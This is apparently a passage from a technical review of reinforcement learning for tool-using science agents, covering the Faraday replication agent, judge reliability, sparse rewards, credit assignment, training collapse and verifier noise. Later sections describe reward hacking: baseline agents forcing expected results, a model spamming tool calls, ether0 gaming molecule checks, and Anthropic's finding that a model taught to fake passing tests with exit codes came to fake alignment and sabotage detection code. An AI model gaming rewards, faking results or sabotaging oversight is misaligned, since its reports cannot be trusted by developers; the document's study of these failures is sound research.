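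Training used a version of GRPO in which the judge also indicates which turns deserve more credit. Each of the 659 updates used eight rollouts on each of ten tasks, for a total of about 52,700 rollouts, or 27 passes through the training tasks.

Falck and colleagues then compared Faraday with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, each working in its own company's coding program, with eight attempts per task. Faraday had the highest average score on 73% of the training tasks and 60% of the test tasks. The test result is the better guide to new problems, because Faraday had practised the training tasks many times. Its 60% is well above the one-third that three equally good agents would each be expected to win, but its average test score was only 6% above Claude's and 8% above GPT-5.5's.

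Faraday's starting model, Qwen3.6-27B, also had access to GPT-5.5 and did worse than every other agent tested, so that access doesn't explain the result. The skill also carried over to a better tool, since a version of Faraday trained only with GPT-5.4 mini scored higher when it could use GPT-5.5.

Falck and colleagues also tested whether better instructions could close the gap. Over 24 rounds, Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote GPT-5.5's instructions after reading its attempts and the judge's comments. The final version describes the common failures in detail and calls using the whole hour the "most-ignored rule", because agents were submitting their work with more than 40 minutes left. The new instructions produced no meaningful improvement. This suggests that describing a failure to the model isn't enough to prevent it, although the search for better instructions used only about 1,900 rollouts, far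 fewer than Faraday's training.

### What Faraday did differently

One test task came from a paper about models that predict the forces on atoms in unfamiliar materials. The missing figure shows that more training data improves these models, including when they are trained on low-temperature simulations and tested at high temperature. Faraday trained a model five times at each dataset size, reported the spread of the results and kept the temperature test. GPT-5.5's best attempt ran each size only once, and it labelled an axis as showing a change of temperature although its data generator had no temperature setting. Faraday's version was also much smaller than the original experiment, but it kept the comparisons the claim depends on.

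In other tasks, the baseline agents built in by hand the result that the experiment was supposed to produce. One figure shows a type of neural network that learns to generate a regular on-off signal. At first, the network failed to learn in both Faraday's and GPT-5.5's attempts. Codex began to set the network's connections by hand, but Faraday stopped it and found a training procedure that worked. GPT-5.5, working alone, used starting values and extra training objectives that pushed the network towards the expected signal, then picked a version that happened to show the right result.

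A chemistry task required a search through a learned map of molecules in which any point can be turned back into a molecule. Faraday built a model that could generate new molecules from points on the map, and used the nearest known molecule if the output was invalid. GPT-5.5 simplified the method so much that the search could only retrieve molecules already in the dataset.

Falck and colleagues picked these examples from the tasks where Faraday had its largest leads, so they don't represent its typical advantage. On average across the training tasks, Faraday scored higher than Claude on experimental effort, support for the claim and the appearance of the figure, and about the same on faithfulness to the method and scientific integrity. The average gain therefore came more from fuller experiments than from avoiding shortcuts.

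Faraday sometimes scaled experiments down too much. When Falck and colleagues asked researchers behind four of the original papers for feedback, one said of a replication that "the problem selected is probably too easy". In a test with enough time and hardware for full-scale experiments, Faraday beat Claude on five of eight tasks, but eight tasks are too few to show a real difference.

Falck and colleagues also made 20 new tasks by changing the dataset or the claim in existing ones, which made it harder to succeed by remembering a published result. Faraday beat GPT-5.5 on 19 of them. This is encouraging evidence of a general skill, but they had not compared the judge's assessments with people's on such tasks.

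### How far to trust the judge

Falck and colleagues tested the judge by asking researchers who had or were working towards PhDs to rank six attempts at the same task. They used Kendall's τ to measure agreement between rankings. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for no relationship and −1 for opposite rankings. If there are no ties, two rankings put a fraction (1 + τ)/2 of all pairs in the same order.

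| Rankings compared | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and a person | 0.19 | About 60% |
| Two people | 0.30 | 65% |
| Two runs of the judge | 0.66 | 83% |

The judge is much more consistent with itself than with people. This consistency makes the reward less noisy, but the judge can repeat the same mistake every time. A simpler judge without task-specific rubrics agreed with people slightly less, at 0.15, though the difference could be due to chance. The figures come from ten tasks chosen because the two judges disagreed about them, so agreement on ordinary tasks may be higher.

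In a second study, people compared Faraday's attempts with those of Claude and GPT-5.5 without knowing which was which, and ranked Faraday first in 29 of 41 comparisons. Falck and colleagues used only Faraday attempts that the judge had scored at least 0.2 above both competitors. The result shows that people usually agree with the judge when Faraday's lead in score is large, but it doesn't show that they prefer Faraday's work on average.

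The same judge scored the tests and supplied Faraday's reward during training. Faraday could therefore have learned to raise the judge's scores in ways that have little to do with good science, even though it never saw the rubrics. The other agents were not trained with this judge. In a fairer comparison, people would rank the agents' attempts at randomly chosen test tasks.

The study also didn't compare reinforcement learning with imitation. Falck and colleagues could have done this by training Qwen3.6-27B to imitate the best of each group of eight rollouts. Without that comparison, the experiment shows that reinforcement learning greatly improved the model's scores, but not whether imitating good replications would have worked as well.

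## Rare successes, long tasks and unstable training

Falck and colleagues trained Faraday in five stages and changed the recipe between stages, partly to keep training stable. Many other training runs on long tasks fail. Some models succeed too rarely to learn anything, and others improve for a while and then can no longer even write a valid tool call.

### Groups with nothing to compare

GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group of rollouts. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the chance that a group contains at least one success and one failure. If each of G rollouts succeeds with probability p, it is

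1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

| Success rate | Groups of 8 with a signal | Groups of 64 with a signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% |
| 1% | 8% | 47% |
| 10% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 99% | Almost 100% |

At a 1% success rate, 92% of groups of eight rollouts produce no gradient, although they use as much compute as the groups that do. The same is true of a task that the model solves 99% of the time. *DRIFT* (2026) calculates that at least 83.2% of groups of eight produce a gradient when the success rate is between 20% and 80%.

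*Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) tested the small model Qwen3-1.7B on 2,000 competition mathematics problems and found 147 that it failed in all 64 attempts. The model can probably solve some of these, since a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem will often fail 64 times in a row. But in ordinary training with groups of eight attempts, these problems would almost never produce a gradient.

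Failures can be informative. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) describes eight failed attempts to solve a problem using a code interpreter. Four used up their 8,192 tokens without running any code, and a fifth ran out after one failed call. The other three reached the limit of eight turns with a program based on a wrong idea. The first five needed to start computing sooner and the other three needed a different algorithm, but all eight got the same reward of 0. The paper's method shows a teacher what went wrong in the failures and trains the model on the teacher's guidance.

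### Getting a first success

The simplest remedy is to make more attempts. At a 1% success rate, a group needs 69 rollouts for an even chance of at least one success and about 230 for a 90% chance. Each Faraday rollout could use a seventh of a GPU for an hour, so 230 rollouts on one task would take up to 33 GPU-hours, not counting the coding agent and the judge.

A warm start raises the success rate before reinforcement learning begins. Dariani and colleagues used one because an untrained model is slow to learn the format for tool calls. A warm start also makes good use of scarce expert work. *Spec-o3* (2026) trained a model to inspect the spectra of possible rare celestial objects. Few complete expert inspections were available, so the model first imitated those and then was trained by reinforcement learning on the much larger number of spectra that had only a label.

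Poor examples, however, can leave a model worse than it was before training. Yu and colleagues gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model a warm start on either the edited solutions from ReTool's warm start or complete rollouts with real tool calls. On AIME 2025, the untrained model scored 16.3% with tools. The average score was 3.7% after training on the edited solutions and 29.8% after training on the real rollouts. The real rollouts show what the model should do before a call and after a failed one, which the edited solutions mostly leave out. This might not explain the whole gap, because the two datasets may also differ in other ways.

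Another option is to begin with easier tasks, an approach called a curriculum. *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima* (2026) analysed a simple simulated task of intercepting a target. A curriculum made little difference when rewards were frequent, but when they were rare, the agent sometimes couldn't learn without one. Yu and colleagues found something similar with a 7-billion-parameter model whose average reward had stayed near zero. The model began to improve after they removed the problems it solved in all or none of eight attempts and adjusted the mix of difficulty among the rest.

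A fixed selection of tasks becomes too easy as the model improves. *MATCH* (Liu, Yin et al., 2026) therefore updated its difficulty estimates throughout training. Each pass used the tasks near the current average difficulty and some of the hardest ones. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 72.2% on API-Bank, a benchmark for tool calls, compared with 66.7% when every pass used all the tasks. But the initial estimates took 128 attempts per task, more than twice the 60 allowed in training. Giving every task the same initial estimate avoided those 128 attempts and scored 68.2%.

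Partial credit lets rollouts in a group earn different rewards even when none succeeds completely. Liu and colleagues give 0.4 for the right tool, 0.3 for the right argument names and 0.3 for the right values, but each part counts only if the earlier ones are correct. If a question asks for a compound's boiling point and the model calls the melting-point tool with the right compound, simply adding the parts would give 0.6 for a useless result. With the condition, the call earns 0. On API-Bank, an all-or-nothing reward produced a score of 64.8%, an earlier additive reward 65.3%, and the conditional reward 72.2%. Partial credit therefore helped very little until the team made it reflect how each part of a tool call depends on the earlier ones. It also requires a reference answer for each part, so it can penalise a valid route that the reference doesn't contain.

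Training with hints is closer to imitation. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) gives the model the beginning of a reference solution and adjusts the length of this hint to control the success rate, since the training signal is strongest when about half the rollouts succeed. This requires a worked solution for each hard problem, and the model must eventually solve problems without the hint.

### Credit for individual steps

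Once some rollouts succeed, training still has to work out why. Suppose the task is to find the mass of the compound from the earlier PubChem example needed to make 250 millilitres of a solution with 0.1 moles per litre. The correct answer is 5.4 grams. Two of eight rollouts succeed, so every token in a failed rollout gets an advantage of −0.58. One of the failures has five steps of equal length:

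| Step | Correct? | Advantage | Advantage with turn weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the identifier | Yes | −0.58 | −0.29 |
| Get the molecular weight, 217.06 | Yes | −0.58 | −0.29 |
| Convert 250 millilitres to 0.25 litres | Yes | −0.58 | −0.29 |
| Run a script that calculates 0.25 × 217.06, leaving out the concentration | No | −0.58 | −1.73 |
| Report 54.3 grams | Follows from the script | −0.58 | −0.29 |

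With a single final reward, training discourages the two correct lookups as much as the faulty script. *TRACE* (2026) points out that such a reward can rank successful rollouts above failed ones but can't separate useful calls from harmful ones within a rollout. The problem gets worse as rollouts get longer, because one early mistake can bring the same penalty to dozens of correct later steps.

Some of these errors cancel out. If all eight rollouts make the same two lookups, the positive advantages from the two successes balance the negative ones from the six failures. If failed rollouts contain more calls, the negative advantages outweigh the positive ones. With two calls in each success and three in each failure, the total is 2 × 2 × 1.73 − 6 × 3 × 0.58, or about −3.5, so training discourages tool calls in general.

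*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) found this imbalance in real training runs. It used a version of GRPO that computes the average reward over turns instead of rollouts. In a group with both successful and failed rollouts, the total credit for tool calls is then negative exactly when the failed rollouts contain more tool-call tokens per turn than the successful ones. This can happen even if most rollouts succeed. During training on mathematics with code, the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model rose and then fell below that of a model trained without tools. The model still called the tool about as often, but fewer of its calls ran successfully.

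Two other effects made the imbalance worse. The loss averages over all tokens, so long rollouts count for more, and failed rollouts tended to be longer. This weighting turned the total credit for tool calls from positive to negative in 73.6% of batches. The model also tended to retry after a failed call, and when the rollout as a whole failed, training penalised even the retries that worked.

The paper's remedy, TACA, has three parts:

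- If the average advantage of a group's tool-call tokens is negative, TACA raises them all equally until the average is zero. In the example with 22 calls of equal length, this adds about 0.16 to each.
- It compares the average rewards of rollouts with and without tools on the same question, then adjusts the tokens that begin a tool call or a direct answer.
- It saves tool calls from successful rollouts and trains the model to imitate them in later updates.

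TACA raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 28.6% to 33.2% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 39.9% to 43.5% for a 3-billion-parameter model. Removing any one part from the smaller model's training lowered its average score by about three points. But TACA doesn't identify which tool calls were useful. In the five-step example, its first adjustment would raise the advantages of the faulty script and the correct lookups by the same amount.

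Other methods try to judge individual steps. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey, counts 56 of them, 35 of which deal at least partly with agents. *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026) describes methods that find rollouts that reach the same state and compare what happens after different actions. Other methods give a separate reward for each turn or ask an outside judge. Rollouts may often reach the same state in database searches, but rarely in a long analysis where each has written different code.

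Falck and colleagues used the judge that already scored Faraday's rollouts. It also gives each turn k a weight uₖ, and the advantage for that turn becomes

Aₖ = uₖA, with Σₖ uₖnₖ = Σₖ nₖ

where A is the rollout's advantage and nₖ is the number of tokens in the turn. The condition on the right keeps the average weight per token at 1, so the weights move credit between turns without changing the total. In the last column of the table, the weights are 3 for the script and 0.5 for the other steps. The correct lookups still get a negative advantage, because the weights can make a penalty smaller but can't turn it into a reward.

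To test the weights, Falck and colleagues continued training from a late version of Faraday with and without them. The reward rose steadily with the weights. Without them, it collapsed after 50 steps, and the gap between the sampler's and the trainer's probabilities eventually grew about a hundredfold. Faraday had already trained for 489 steps with equal credit for every turn, so the weights can't be necessary at every stage. The judge gave the most credit to early and middle turns and to those that delegated work to the coding agent. This seems reasonable, but the study doesn't compare the weights with a researcher's view of which turns mattered.

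### When tool calls fall apart

In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses* (2026), Hao, Jin and colleagues examined a more abrupt failure. They trained two small Qwen models on 300 tasks from BFCL, the tool-call benchmark used earlier to test error repair. A rollout earned 1 if the model completed the whole multi-turn task correctly and 0 otherwise. When they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO alone, its reward suddenly dropped to almost zero.

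To find out what had gone wrong, the team sorted the model's outputs into four groups: valid tool calls, normal text, text with stray tool-call formatting, and outputs with almost no content. At first, nearly all outputs were valid calls or normal text. Stray formatting then spread through the text responses, and eventually the model mostly opened a tool call and immediately ended its turn. Training had made the special tokens that mark the start of a call and the end of a turn far too likely.

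A second test showed that the collapse had damaged how the model wrote tool calls in the format used in training but left most of its underlying ability to use tools intact. On ACEBench, another benchmark with unfamiliar tools, the collapsed model scored 0 with that format but 24.75% with a different one, almost as much as the untrained model's 26%.

Hao and colleagues then compared several ways to combine imitation with reinforcement learning. The scores are percentages, and the two ACEBench columns are for Qwen2.5-1.5B:

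| Training | BFCL, Qwen2.5-1.5B | BFCL, Qwen3-1.7B | ACEBench, training format | ACEBench, new format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 12.5 | 31.6 | 26.0 |
| Imitation | 16.75 | 20.0 | 24.1 | 0.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 24.75 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 17.25 | 0.0 | 6.5 | 0.0 |
| One correct solution in each group of eight | 1.5 | 0.0 | 23.2 | 25.75 |
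| Hints for two rollouts in each group | 0.0 | 0.75 | 0.0 | 22.5 |
| Alternating, with correct solutions to failed tasks | 20.0 | 23.25 | 21.6 | 8.75 |
| Alternating, with solutions and written reviews of attempts | 25.75 | 19.5 | 25.8 | 12.0 |

Only the alternating methods worked well for both models. After a period of reinforcement learning, the model imitates correct solutions to the tasks on which every rollout failed, which are the tasks GRPO learns nothing from. It then returns to reinforcement learning for a longer period. In the last version, another language model also reviews the attempts, and the model being trained learns to write these reviews.

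Adding correct solutions or hints directly to the groups didn't help. Both make the model learn from text it would not have written, and Hao and colleagues found that the model then moved much further from its starting point than in ordinary reinforcement learning. A warm start didn't protect Qwen3-1.7B either, which the team attributes to a small mismatch in format. The reinforcement learning prompts included an empty reasoning section that the imitation examples lacked.

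Both alternating methods kept training stable, but they left the model worse on ACEBench than before training, especially in the new format. The experiment was also small. Dariani and colleagues trained larger models on chemistry questions by reinforcement learning alone and found that they improved, so collapse is a risk rather than the usual result.

### Settling on one method

A model can also stop exploring while its tool calls remain valid. The usual warning sign is a fall in *entropy*, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

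H = −Σᵥ π(v | context) log π(v | context)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. With natural logarithms, H is 0 when one token is certain and 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely. In *What Broke & Why*, a search agent's average entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps, which is roughly like going from a 95–5 choice between two tokens to a 99–1 choice.

*Long-MDR* (2026) points out that small changes in the probability of each choice add up over a long task. If a model faces 20 decisions and picks its favourite option 95% of the time, it picks the favourite all 20 times in 36% of rollouts. At 99%, it does so in 82%.

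The reward does not prevent a model from settling on one method. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that a model that always uses one correct method earns the same reward as one that divides its attempts among ten correct methods. If a method happens to succeed more often in early batches, the model uses it more, so it appears more often in later batches and is reinforced again.

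Many teams add a penalty for KL divergence from the starting model, multiplied by a coefficient β. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that a fixed penalty can't always preserve variety. Suppose two methods are equally common at the start and succeed 80% and 60% of the time. In the simplest version of this problem, the best policy favours the better method by a ratio of e^(0.2/β). With β = 0.1, it uses that method 88% of the time, but with β = 0.02 it almost never uses the other one. The paper proposes prompting the model to produce several strategies and balancing how fast each becomes more common.

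A less direct remedy is to raise the clipping limit described earlier, which stops a token from contributing once its probability rises too far. With a limit of 1.28, a token with a probability of 1% can reach only about 1.3% in one update, so the limit holds back rare choices the most. When Yu and colleagues raised it from 1.28 to 1.315, a 7-billion-parameter model reached the same performance in 60 steps instead of 100, but raising it to 1.35 made a 4-billion-parameter model learn worse in the long run. Training on a wider variety of problems also kept entropy higher, and the 4-billion-parameter model passed 50% on AIME 2025 in 150 steps, compared with 220 steps when trained on mathematics alone.

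Lower entropy can also mean that the model has learned which choices work. *Long-MDR* therefore intervenes only when entropy keeps falling and the reward has stopped rising. It returns to a version of the model from before the decline, then continues training with a lower learning rate and a larger entropy bonus. High entropy can be a warning too. In Faraday's failed run without turn weights, entropy rose sharply before it collapsed.

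### Noise in the reward

An inconsistent verifier gives different scores to equally good rollouts. When all the rollouts in a group are equally good, GRPO magnifies these errors when it divides by the standard deviation, just as it magnifies the trivial reward differences described earlier.

Averaging K independent judgements divides the variance of the noise by K. Suppose two rollouts deserve scores of 0.6 and 0.7, and the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. One judgement of each puts them in the wrong order 24% of the time, while an average of three does so 11% of the time. Averaging doesn't correct mistakes that the judge makes every time. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), going from one judgement to 16 raised accuracy only from 74.7% to 77.5%, partly because the judge kept making the same mistakes on hard examples.

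Faraday's reward came from one judgement per rollout for most of training and from the average of three in the last stages. With 80 rollouts per update and up to ten minutes per judgement, three judgements per rollout could take 40 hours of judging time per update, spread over many machines. Task-specific rubrics reduced this time, because the simpler judge without them needed eight judgements to get its share of noise as low as the rubric judge's with three.

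Random errors often slow learning without sending it in the wrong direction. Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts a share a of bad answers and wrongly rejects a share b of good ones, with errors unrelated to anything else about the answer. The average reward for a policy with success rate p is then

a + (1 − a − b)p

This still rises with p as long as a + b is below 1. With 20% errors of each kind, the useful signal is 60% of its full size, and the model needs more rollouts to separate it from the noise. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports experiments that fit the prediction that such noise mainly affects how fast the model learns. Consistent errors are more dangerous, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes earlier evidence that models can learn to exploit a judge's biases.

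### Why imitation stays in the recipe

Many of these remedies bring back some form of imitation. Warm starts and hints use worked solutions, TACA replays the model's own successful calls, and Hao and colleagues alternate imitation with reinforcement learning. Narayanan and colleagues also alternated the two, in longer stages, to train ether0. Imitation gives the model valid formats and first successes, which a reward can't create, and reinforcement learning then improves on them.

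A warm start isn't always needed, though. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, the untrained 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 62.5% on API-Bank. Imitating 4,000 examples lowered this to 47.1%, and imitating 400 before GRPO gave 54.1%. ToolRL, an earlier method that used reinforcement learning without a warm start, reached 64.3%. The length of the tasks may explain why these results differ from those of Hao and colleagues. Liu and colleagues split each multi-step task into single steps with a reference answer for each, so a model that was already fairly good could earn rewards often. The models that collapsed had to complete the whole task before earning any reward.

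## When a high score is not good science

A model can earn more reward every week of a stable training run without getting better at science. The reward measures how often rollouts satisfy the verifier, and the verifier only approximates what its developers want. *Reward hacking* means gaining reward without achieving what the developers want. It doesn't require intent, because training makes a rewarded rollout more likely whether the reward came from good chemistry or from a gap in the verifier.

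### Why harder searching finds more errors

Suppose a program predicts how tightly molecules bind to a protein. It is usually about right, but one proposed molecule in 10,000 has an odd structure that makes the program predict an absurdly high value. A chemist who picks the highest-scoring of 10 proposals has a 0.1% chance of picking one of these errors. With 1,000 proposals the chance is about 10%, and with 100,000 it is almost certain. The program is equally accurate in all three cases, but a larger search is more likely to select one of its worst errors.

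Small errors do much less harm than rare, large ones. If true quality and prediction error are independent and follow bell curves of the same width, then on average half of the winner's lead over the average score is real, however many proposals there are. The top-scoring of 10 proposals is typically 1.1 standard deviations above average in true quality, and the top-scoring of 1,000 is 2.3 above. More searching therefore still finds better molecules, though the improvement is smaller than their scores suggest.

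Reinforcement learning also makes a model more likely to produce answers like the ones that scored well. The last stage of ether0's training had 1.3 million answers, so an exploit that appeared in one of every 10,000 would turn up about 130 times, and more often as training reinforced it.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) predicts that developers will eventually fail to keep up with reward hacking, because they now find and close loopholes by hand while the optimisation that finds new ones keeps getting stronger. It also predicts more hacking as models get more possible actions. Tools add many such actions. For example, a model that can run code may be able to change the files that a verifier reads.

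However, a gap in the verifier does no harm until a model tries it, and some models do so more readily than others. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Under reinforcement learning, Qwen models learned to use the exploits very slowly unless their instructions told them to look for them. Prime Intellect, an AI company, plants an exploit by rewarding a model for including an arbitrary word such as "silver" in its prose, then varies the training to see what makes the model discover the exploit faster or slower.

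Newer models may depend less on luck to find exploits. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* argues that these models often reason about how their work will be evaluated and then take several steps to get a high score by improper means. If so, they could find an exploit early in training even if it is too obscure to find through random attempts.

### Two false successes for every real one

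As noted earlier, verifier errors do the most damage when real successes are rare. Suppose that 1% of a model's attempts are truly correct, and that the verifier passes all of these but also passes 2% of the rest. Out of 10,000 attempts, 100 are correct and 198 are false successes, so the false share of the rewarded attempts is

198 / (100 + 198) = 66%

A verifier that rejects 98% of wrong answers therefore gives two thirds of its rewards to wrong answers. Training reinforces all 298 attempts equally.

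What happens next depends on why the verifier made its mistakes. In one case, each wrong answer has a 2% chance of passing, like a noisy measurement. In the other, 2% of the wrong answers use a trick that always passes. The table shows what happens if the model repeatedly learns to reproduce its own rewarded attempts in the same proportions:

| Rounds of training | Score, random errors | Truly correct, random errors | Score, one trick | Truly correct, one trick |
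|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 34.9% | 33.6% | 100% | 33.6% |
| 2 | 96.3% | 96.2% | 100% | 33.6% |

Random errors hardly matter in the end, because a correct method always passes and a wrong one rarely does. With the trick, the model reaches a perfect score after one round, even though two thirds of its answers are still wrong. Every attempt then earns the same reward, so further training doesn't change the model.

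The example assumes that the honest method never fails. Occasional failure is more realistic, because real science is harder than most tricks. If the honest method fails one time in ten, the odds in favour of the trick grow by a factor of 1/0.9 each round. After 20 more rounds, the trick accounts for about 94% of attempts.

### Calling every tool

ChemToolBench provides a simple measured example. Dariani and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B for 100 steps with several versions of the reward. They left out the warm start, in which the model first imitates good rollouts, because it might delay bad behavior. One version rewarded only recall, the share of required calls that the model made, and another used F1, which also accounts for precision.

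| Reward | Calls per question | Repeated calls | Precision | Recall | Attempts that never answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 18.33 | 49.6% | 19.7% | 98.3% | 97.0% |
| F1 | 3.06 | 1.1% | 94.3% | 90.0% | 0.0% |

The questions need 3.15 tool calls on average. A model rewarded for recall, the share of required calls it made, used almost six times as many calls, and half of them were repeats. In 97% of attempts, it used up its budget without giving an answer. Yet it had the highest recall of any version in the experiment.

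The arithmetic explains why. Take a question with three required calls. Under the recall reward, a model that makes exactly those three earns 1, and so does a model that makes 18 calls including those three. If a model makes three calls and gets one wrong, its recall is 2/3 and it earns 0.33 on the scale from −1 to 1. Extra calls therefore cost nothing and insure against missing one. F1 is

2 × correct calls / (calls made + calls required)

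The model with 18 calls scores 6/21, or 0.29, which converts to a reward of −0.43. The model with three correct calls still gets a reward of 1.

The precision term removed the fault completely, but recall fell from 98.3% to 90.0%. A model penalized for unnecessary calls will sometimes leave out a necessary one. The lower recall is worth accepting here because an attempt with no answer is useless to a chemist.

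Dariani and colleagues also tried to reward the answer itself, by checking whether it contained the values that the tools should return. This check was too strict because it required exact matches. The models reported 92% of numerical values to within 1%, but only 57% matched exactly. An answer that gives a molecular weight of 217.06 as 217.1, for example, would fail. Of the versions that included precision, this one trained least stably. Developers who tighten a verifier after finding an exploit therefore risk making it reject good answers.

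### How ether0 got around its checks

ether0's developers met a longer series of exploits. In one type of problem, the model has to propose a molecule with a given formula. Narayanan, Braza and colleagues (2025), in *ether0*, give the example C₂₇H₃₇N₃O₄ and explain that the verifier judges only the atom count and whether the molecule is plausible. Counting atoms is easy to program. Deciding what is plausible turned out to be the hard part.

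A smaller example is the task of proposing a molecule with the formula C₂H₆O₂. The ordinary answer is ethylene glycol, which is used in antifreeze. But a model can also start from ethanol and insert a second oxygen next to the first, which gives ethyl hydroperoxide, an unstable compound with the same formula. Narayanan and colleagues found that ether0 learned this kind of shortcut, adding peroxides, which contain two linked oxygens, to reach the right number of oxygens. When asked to make a molecule more soluble, it added hydrazines, which contain two linked nitrogens.

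Andrew White, who helped lead the project, describes another behavior in an interview with Latent Space, a podcast about AI engineering. The model placed nitrogen atoms in a row to reach the required number. White says that three in a row make a compound explosive, and he had told colleagues that the model's six-nitrogen compounds were impossible. Then a paper in *Nature* reported that chemists had made a six-nitrogen molecule, under extreme conditions and with great difficulty. White still regards the model's proposals as reward hacking. The model was including the required number of nitrogens, and its reward did not take into account how anyone might make the molecule.

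The team first tried handwritten rules, machine-learning models and a standard score for drug-likeness, but the model learned to get around all of them. Listing acceptable structures worked much better than listing bad ones. The team collected molecules for which there was evidence that somebody had made them, such as a recorded laboratory test. It then cut them into rings and into fragments consisting of an atom and everything within two bonds of it. A proposed molecule passes only if all its rings and fragments are on these lists.

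Using a list of permitted pieces partly answers the argument that patching must fail, because it rejects tricks nobody has thought of, which a list of forbidden structures would miss. But the strict check also rejected many answers during training, which made rewards rarer.

It didn't solve every problem either, because some known molecules contain awkward groups, such as the peroxide in the malaria drug artemisinin. ether0 began to overuse nitro groups, which are common in chemistry but usually undesirable in a drug. In response, when the team collected the specialist models' answers for the general model to imitate, it discarded those with nitro groups, peroxides, hydrazines, long carbon chains and a few other features. It couldn't do this for the task of completing a partial molecule, because too few answers would have remained. Then, in the last 50 steps of reinforcement learning, it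 gave correct molecules without these features a bonus of 1.

The bonus was meant to discourage nitro groups without marking correct answers as wrong. But GRPO scores each answer relative to the others in its group, and ether0 trained with groups of four answers. If three answers are correct and clean, they get a reward of 2 each, and a correct answer with a nitro group gets 1. Its advantage is then −1.73, the same as a wrong answer would get among three correct ones without the bonus. If the other three answers are wrong, the same nitro compound has an advantage of +1.73. So the bonus discourages nitro groups only where the model can already do better, which seems sensible.

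Latent Space's *Automating Science* summarises White's account of another series of exploits, which appeared when ether0 had to propose a reaction that makes a target molecule. The model added nitrogen gas to the ingredients, because nitrogen can be bought and takes no part in the reaction. It later used acid–base reactions that move a single atom. Such a reaction might make an acid from its sodium salt, which is chemically valid but leaves the hard part of the synthesis undone. White ended up building the large catalogue of purchasable compounds that the verifier consults.

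White calls the experience the opposite of the bitter lesson, the observation that general methods with more computing power tend to beat hand-built ones. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* makes the same comparison. ether0's learning method was general, but its verifier repeatedly needed a chemist's attention.

The model's reasoning changed too, although no reward depended on it. It made up chemicals, mixed in Arabic and sometimes wandered off the subject. The team used a language model to remove poor reasoning from the examples for the next stage of imitation. The Arabic disappeared, but during the following stage of reinforcement learning the model began to use Cyrillic, so the team added a program that detects other alphabets. Reasoning can drift this much when the reward covers only the final answer. The drift wasn't reward hacking, because Cyrillic letters earned nothing.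 The filtering also raised test scores by a few percentage points.

### Predicted molecules and real ones

Drug designers have long used quick calculations in place of experiments. A docking program fits a molecule into a model of a protein's pocket and estimates how strongly the two bind. Large molecules touch the pocket in more places, so a search for high docking scores tends to favour molecules that are too big. The drug-likeness score QED combines eight properties, including weight and the number of aromatic rings, but doesn't measure whether a molecule treats a disease. Scores for ease of synthesis often depend on how common a molecule's fragments are, but a molecule made of common fragments can still be very hard to make.

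Renz and colleagues showed the problem in 2019, in *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization*, before language models were common in chemistry. They wrote a trivial generator that takes a known molecule and inserts one carbon atom at random. It did well on standard measures of whether generated molecules are valid, new and similar to real ones, so these measures could hardly distinguish a useful generator from one that makes meaningless changes.

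They also tested generators that search for molecules active against a chosen protein. They split laboratory data in half and trained a predictor on each half. They rewarded the generator for maximising the first predictor's score and used the second as a check. The first predictor's score rose much further than the second's, even though both predicted the same property. Part of the gain therefore came from quirks of the first predictor and its data.

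Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto disputed this explanation in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules* (2022). They attributed the gap to the predictors rather than the search, and showed that it could disappear with better predictors. On either account, the reward should come from a predictor that is reliable on the molecules the search will visit, but neither explains how to establish that reliability for molecules unlike those in the data.

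Physical simulation has the same problem. In the same podcast, White argues that two widely used methods, molecular dynamics and density functional theory, don't model the world correctly. His example is that researchers simulate water at 330 kelvin (57 °C) to reproduce its behaviour at room temperature. A known correction like this is manageable in a single study, but a model trained for thousands of steps inside the simulation would learn to exploit errors that nobody has a correction for.

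A filter that is useful for choosing experiments can still be a poor reward. Suppose prediction programs pick 300 protein designs for a laboratory to test, and 30 of them bind to their targets. That could be a good result if far fewer would have bound without the programs. But if a developer used the same filter as the reward, and the new designs that passed it bound at the same rate, nine in ten rewarded designs would fail to bind.

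### From one exploit to wider misconduct

A model that learns to cheat on one task may behave worse elsewhere. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They continued training a pretrained model on ordinary text mixed with about 1% invented documents that described ways to cheat on coding tasks. One trick is to end the program early with an exit code that makes the tests appear to have passed. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on coding environments from Anthropic's own training where such tricks could work.

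The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to misbehave in tests unrelated to the coding tasks. It cooperated with malicious requests and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts. The documents alone hadn't caused this, since the misbehavior didn't increase until the model learned to cheat.

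The experiment was designed to make cheating likely. The production models Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 showed none of this misconduct in the same tests. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* repeated the procedure with Olmo-7B, a small open model, and only partly reproduced the effect. The effect is therefore real, but its size seems to depend on the model and the rest of its training.

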